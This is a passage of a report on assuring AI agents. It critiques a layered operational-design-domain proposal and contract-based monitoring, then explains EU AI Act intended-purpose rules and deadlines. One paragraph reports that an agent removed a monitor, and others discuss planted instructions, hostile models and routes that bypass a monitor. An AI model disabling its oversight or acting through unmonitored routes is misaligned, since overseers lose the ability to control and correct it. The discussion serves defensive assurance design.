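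The timing argument is sound, but it supports the claim of three layers less strongly than the paper's title suggests. If one program made all three checks at the right times, the researchers would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes the claim difficult to refute. Their better argument is the practical one that explicit boundaries let an auditor measure each layer's failure rate separately.

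The paper reports no experiments, and its figures are illustrative. It gives the user, operational and functional layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. In the worst case, their failures never coincide, so the chance that all three succeed is at least:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77

If the operational layer's probability fell to 0.75, this minimum would fall to 0.62. Increasing the other two probabilities to 0.99 would raise it only to 0.73. Good checks on a robot's plans and movements therefore can't make up for a poor check on its ODD.

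Some of the paper's other calculations are wrong or inconsistent. One formula adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. This gives a maximum, because it omits the correction for all three failing at once, but the researchers present it as a minimum. In their table it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 from the complete formula. Another formula that should also be exact gives 0.857, so the illustrative inputs cannot all be true together. These errors do not affect the 0.77 minimum or the case for checking the ODD separately, but they make the formulas unsuitable for use in an assurance case.

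Real probabilities would be hard to obtain. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical methods that assume independent trials don't apply directly. The company would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever it replaced the model.

### Whether the proposal suits software work

The billing agent has a counterpart to each part of the robot's ODD:

| Care robot | Billing agent |
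|---|---|
| Layout of the building | The systems and accounts it can reach |
| What its sensors can detect | Whether the customer records are complete and up to date |
| Time of day and who is present | Whether the accounts are closed for month-end, or a colleague is editing the same record |
| Authorised areas | Permissions and approvals |
| Residents' privacy | Who may learn that a customer is in debt |

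The middle layer therefore carries over well, and the first needs little change. The functional layer fits less well, because a billing action has no path through space. The gateway can examine a £40 credit in full before it happens, so one program could check both the ODD and the action. But the gateway can't detect a harmful sequence, such as many small credits to one customer, from a single action. The counterpart of the functional layer is therefore a check on the agent's history.

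*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a check of this kind. It treats the agent's behaviour as a sequence of tool calls and gives each contract a running status of idle, active or failed. A contract has a set of assumptions A and a set of guarantees G, and an agent with possible behaviours M satisfies it if:

M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

The agent must meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail, the agent satisfies the contract whatever it does. Suppose the billing contract assumes accurate customer records. If somebody has merged two customers by mistake, the agent could send one customer's invoices to the other without breaking the contract. The company therefore has to monitor the assumptions as well as the agent.

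Software agents can also change their own surroundings more easily than the care robot can. The robot can't reclassify Room 15, but a software agent with broad access might create an account, install a tool or, as happened at OpenAI, remove a monitor. The check on the ODD therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't edit.

Enforcement also has to cover every route by which the agent can act. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states this condition for agents that test computer security, whose job may include attacking systems. The operator authorises particular targets, kinds of action, budgets and destinations for information. Enforcement is meant to hold even if the model is hostile or somebody has planted instructions in its input, but only if the monitor can observe the agent's effects. If the billing agent could also reach the bank through an employee's open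 browser, the gateway would not record what the agent did there.

The three-layer proposal also covers only one agent at a time. If a sales agent asks the billing agent for a credit, the user layer cannot confirm that a person authorised the request. Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that would trace each instruction to a verified person, and call this the most important extension. Until somebody builds and tests such a layer, the billing agent should treat messages from other agents as information and take instructions only from named staff. The ODD proposal is already useful as a list of conditions to check, but it cannot yet supply the failure rates that an assurance case would need.

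### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under EU law, the limit on a general-purpose system depends partly on how its provider describes it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a company sells an assistant for drafting letters, using it to rank job applicants would be foreseeable misuse, since many offices have both the assistant and CVs to review.

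The EU's AI Act places much heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment and credit checks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would settle some of these unclear cases against the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Under a similar rule for cars, Tesla could not have relied on the warnings in its manual while telling the public that its system could drive in all conditions.

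The guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

### Who is responsible when a general model screens CVs

CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft prohibits using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but a company's staff do so anyway. The company would have changed the system's intended purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. A lawyer quoted in the article calls this a "massive time bomb" because companies might not realise it had happened. Having a recruiter review every result would not help because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk.

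According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must normally help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

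The exception sensibly rewards providers for setting clear limits, but it also gives an employer who ignores a ban the provider's duties without any right to the evidence needed to meet them. It could also tempt a provider to prohibit all high-risk uses but do little to prevent them. The Commission's rule about marketing would reduce that temptation if the final guidelines keep it. An employer can protect itself more directly by not giving the assistant permission to access the recruitment mailbox.

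These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates, from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), are now:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
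| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit checks |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

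A company that starts screening CVs with AI before December 2027 may stay outside the high-risk rules even after that date. Legal 500 explains that the rules cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Providers update general-purpose models every few months, so an employer relying on this exemption would have to judge whether each update significantly changed the system's design.
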